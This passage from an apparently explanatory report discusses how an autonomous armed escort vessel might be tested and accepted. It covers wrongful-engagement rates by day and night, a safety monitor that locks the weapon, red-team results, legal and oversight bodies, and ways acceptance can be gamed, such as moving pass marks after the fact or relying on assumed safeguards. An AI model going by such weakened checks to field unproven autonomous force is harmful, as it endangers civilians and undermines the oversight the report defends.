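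| By night, it stays within the same limit | 1,000 boats, one shadow shot at an unlit boat | 1 in 211 | How often unlit boats fool it | Nobody yet |
| It fires at no more than 1 ferry in a million | 2,995 simulated ferries and 2,995 orders sent to the monitor, no failures | 1 in a million, if escort and monitor fail independently | Whether heavy rain fools both radars | Acceptance official |
| The backup takes over safely | 6,480 monitor tests and 59 handovers, no failures | 1 failed handover in 20 | Faults in the monitor's own position source | Acceptance official |
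| Operators reject bad requests to fire | 29 planted requests, all by day, all rejected | 1 in 10 gets through | How tired operators perform, and any operator at night | Commander |
| It acts as the commander meant | 80 staged cases on which two officers agreed | 77 of 80 (pass mark 76) | The 20 cases on which they disagreed | Commander |
| It stops 18 attackers in 20 | Last red-team round | 13 of 20; as many as 56% might get through | Tactics the red team didn't try | Nobody yet |

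The day and night transits together produced one shadow shot in 4,750 boats, which is just enough to support the claim that the escort meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. The shot came at night, and the 1,000 boats in the night transits are too few to support that claim for night alone. The test plan called for separate day and night figures from the start, so nobody chose the split afterwards to isolate the failure. One shot doesn't show that the escort is worse at night, because a shot that was equally likely at any boat would have fallen at night about 21% of the time.

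The programme office can reasonably reply that in stage 2 an operator must approve every shot, and operators let through at most 1 bad request in 10. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most 1 wrongful engagement per 2,110 civilian boats at night, well within the limit. But the operators saw only daytime requests in the trial. At night they would see the same dark picture that the escort misclassified, so the 1 in 10 bound may not apply. The reply would be much stronger if operators had rejected 29 planted requests involving unlit boats.

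The decision is to accept the escort under narrower operating limits. By day, it moves to stage 2 and fires only with an operator's approval, while after dark it goes back to watching and warning with its weapon disconnected. A crewed boat stays with the convoy because the escort stops 13 attackers in 20, well short of 18. Acceptance lapses after 180 days unless someone renews it on new evidence.

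Rejecting the vessel outright would waste a good daytime result, since the vessel adds some protection alongside the crewed boat. But a commander with no crewed boat to spare should reject it as a guard. To get the vessel accepted for night use, the supplier has to fix the problem with unlit boats and start a new count of night transits. Sixty transits of 50 civilian boats each, with no shadow shots, would be enough. Adding them to the old count would give the vessel a second attempt at a test it had failed.

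### Who decides, and who is independent

| Who | What they decide | Whom they should be independent of |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | When to submit the case | No one, since its job is to deliver the vessel |
| Test agency | Whether the evidence supports each claim | Programme office and supplier |
| Legal reviewers | Whether the law would forbid the weapon's use | Programme office and supplier |
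| Senior officials | Whether the armed forces should field such a weapon | The service that is buying it |
| Commander | Whether to use it on a given mission | Anyone who gains when more vessels enter service |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own method and need not publish the result. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous ones.

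When a learned model picks the targets, lawyers need to know how often the escort mistakes fishermen for attackers, and in what conditions, because they can't carry out this review from a description of the hardware alone. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, summarises 22 testing practices drawn up by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. One is to design test requirements so that legal reviews are possible. For the escort, the lawyers might find daytime use lawful and ask for more evidence about the night. They don't decide whether 1 in 1,000 is a good limit, so a weapon can pass their review and still be a bad purchase.

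The escort may be exempt from the directive's senior reviews because it is a supervised defensive weapon. If it is, the test agency and the lawyers may be the only people outside the programme who examine the case closely, which makes the agency's independence more important.

The commander is the last to decide and may know the least about the tests. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz described a danger that his interviewer, Schneider, summed up as "generals over-trusting their dashboards". A commander who is told only that a system was "accepted" runs that risk. The commander could read the table above in ten minutes, and its fourth column lists what to watch for at sea.

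### Britain and NATO

The American senior review depends on what a weapon does, while in Britain the level of approval depends on how risky the project is. Under JSP 936, a defence organisation can approve minor and moderate ethical risks itself. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to a minister. AI that helps to apply force gets special attention, so the escort would probably need approval from near the top of this scale.

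Teams rate the risk that remains if all the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". For the escort, this would assume that the monitor always locks the weapon when it should, which the trial has to establish. A team could therefore send a dangerous vessel to a junior approver by describing a safeguard that sounds good but doesn't work. Rating the project again with the monitor's measured failure rate would prevent this.

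JSP 936 is stricter than the American directive about some of the steps in between. A separate verification team checks a learned model on data kept apart from the training and test data. Teams must define the approved operating envelope and monitor whether the system stays inside it. Each major defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk, so there is always a named person to ask. The policy forbids adopting AI where assurance methods leave too much uncertainty.

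How much of this happens in practice is less certain. In its cover note, the ministry called the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet.

Newer British guidance on testing in general moves away from a single acceptance decision. The Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, describes "a shift from testing performance to coaching it", with evaluation throughout a system's life and more data from exercises and operations. The ministry favours this shift because satellites can watch its test ranges, the ranges can't easily reproduce the jamming of a real war, and it expects some systems to need updates within minutes or hours.

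Coaching would suit the escort's developers well, but a tester who has spent a year helping to improve a vessel is a poor judge of whether it passes. The buyer could use different people to coach and to judge. Updates within hours are harder to reconcile with acceptance, because the escort must repeat months of transits whenever it gets new recognition software. The guidance doesn't explain how a weapon could be updated that quickly and still go through acceptance.

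NATO has principles for the responsible use of AI, but it doesn't accept weapons on its members' behalf. When Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936 in November 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI. British officers must satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy, so an American acceptance certificate wouldn't be enough for a British convoy. A common NATO certificate could spare allies from repeating each other's trials if it came with the operating envelope and the results for each condition.

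### What has changed in Washington

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give itself and the defence secretary an independent view of whether weapons work in combat. On 27 May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) puts the earlier number at 118. The Government Accountability Office counted 126 authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025.

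The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. More worryingly, in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on a fast-track route for buying weapons. The office's staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. They also reported gaps in their expertise in electronic warfare, which they would need to test an uncrewed vessel against jammers. The auditors found a risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but no confirmed case.

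Such cases may become harder to find because the Pentagon scrapped its public weapons testing reports in August 2026 (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for the command. According to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the systems would be tested in realistic exercises and, "when possible, combat" to show which to expand.

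The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote to industry on 19 October that "Evidence will decide outcomes" and that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". MeriTalk reported that the letter gave no date for the start of operational testing. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* also quotes the two men as saying that "Urgency does not excuse imprecision".

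These are good promises, but combat produces some kinds of evidence much faster than others. Over 100 transits, the hypothetical escort vessel would meet about 100 attackers and 5,000 civilian boats. Everyone would notice if it let attackers through, but wrongful engagements would be rarer and much easier to miss. If decisions to expand a system's use are based only on visible results, a vessel that fires too readily could be approved for wider use.

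The new arrangements also bring testers closer to users. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a robotics command its own budget and operational test authority. The services already run their own test agencies, but the central office that checks those agencies is now much smaller.

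West and Strasiser set deadlines in a memo dated 30 November, which Vincent reported on 2 December. They plan to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year and send the president a nominee to lead it by 7 January 2027. If Congress doesn't legislate, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". None of the milestones Vincent reported sets a standard for accepting a weapon.

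### Speed and independence

Supporters of faster fielding point out that people also die because of delays, and those deaths don't appear in a test report. Hegseth has said he intends to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in using them. Slow tests can also produce results for a machine that is already outdated. In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, Ryan (2026) quotes Robert Brovdi, head of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that new technology sometimes overtakes a drone before its purchase is complete. After a trial of attack drones under jamming in Alaska, an official at the Defense Innovation Unit said the United States was "really far behind", according to Military Times' *Jammed and confused* (2025).

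Holding an autonomous vessel to a standard that no current weapon meets could keep it out of service even if it is less likely to harm civilians than existing weapons. Horowitz notes, for example, that no human supervises a radar-seeking missile after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on a school.

Jones adds that programme offices complained the old test office was a "black box" that sometimes demanded new tests late in development. He favours a 2025 Senate proposal that would end the office's power to approve test plans in advance but give it continuous access to raw data. This is a better argument for reform than the staff cuts, because after the cuts only 45 people would be left to read all that data.

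Defenders of independent testing cite two Army programmes. The Army rushed the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun into production, and the Pentagon cancelled it after it mistook a latrine's exhaust fans for aircraft and fired at them in operational testing. With the Bradley armoured vehicle, a colonel had to fight for realistic live-fire tests, which then exposed fatal weaknesses that gentler tests had missed. The people who ran those programmes may have been honest, but their budgets and careers depended on a pass, and the soldiers who would ride in the vehicles had no say.

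The test office may not have slowed programmes much, either. Jones cites a 2015 study by the Government Accountability Office, which found that the office had disputes with fewer than 10% of programmes from 2010 to 2014, and that these disputes usually had modest effects on cost and schedule. Mistakes also affect more systems now. In 2026, the Pentagon delivered more than 1,300 attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels to its command for the Middle East, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026).

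Neither side of this argument is right in every case, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers damage a ship in 1 transit in 50, and full use of the escort would halve that. Waiting 190 transits for the escort to reach stage 3 would mean about two more damaged ships. If allowed to fire throughout those transits, an escort exactly at the civilian limit would wrongly engage about 10 boats, while one ten times better would wrongly engage about one. Early release looks reasonable for the better escort and much less so for the worse one, and the buyer needs the trial to find out which it has.

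The arguments for speed therefore most strongly support testing earlier, removing duplicated paperwork and sharing data. They give little reason to let the seller or the programme office judge the result, because the 190 transits take the same time regardless of who reviews the recordings.

### How the decision goes wrong

After the escort stops only 13 of 20 attackers, the programme office might propose lowering the pass mark to 12, arguing that the red team had better boats than any real attacker. That could be true, but the office should have said so before the round. The test agency can expose the change if it keeps its own dated copy of the plan and prints the original mark beside the new one.

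Waivers are harder to spot because each one usually seems sensible when someone grants it. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior-review requirements, except the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. On a smaller scale, the escort's commander might let the escort fire at night to protect one convoy of medical supplies. Unless the waiver is limited to that convoy or has an end date, the next watch may treat it as standing permission. A monthly list of open waivers, with the number of transits made under each, would show which exceptions have become routine.

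An average can hide poor performance in one condition, as the combined day and night figure nearly did, so trials and failures should be reported separately for every declared condition. But with 60 combinations of conditions, a vessel that is equally good in all of them will still do badly in a few by chance, so reviewers need fresh trials of a suspicious combination before drawing conclusions from it.

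Held-back scenarios can reveal that developers trained on the test, but a test can also contain clues to the right answer. Whelan and Frant (2026), in *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, asked language models to analyse conflicts and scored whether they considered women and affected communities. The models averaged 0.65 out of 1 when the prompt named those groups, but 0.08 when it resembled the brief reports practitioners use. Whelan and Frant are advocates who measured compliance with a policy they support, but the drop is large enough to take seriously. In the escort's trial, a simulator that labelled a boat "captives aboard" would similarly prompt the system to consider people it might otherwise overlook, so testers should remove any clue that real sensors wouldn't supply.

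Finally, people use an approved system for jobs it wasn't tested for. Another commander might borrow the escort to guard a harbour, where ferries pass every few minutes and small boats come much closer. The experts behind the 22 practices recommend a new search for hazards before any such move. A supplier can also change the job unintentionally, by adding a learned component to a part testers had treated as ordinary software. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose where they use AI, to avoid such "hidden AI".

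The simplest check for the escort is to compare its logs with its approved envelope every week. If the logs record transits with live weapons after dark, the commander is using a vessel that the buyer never accepted for that purpose, even if it hasn't fired at anyone.
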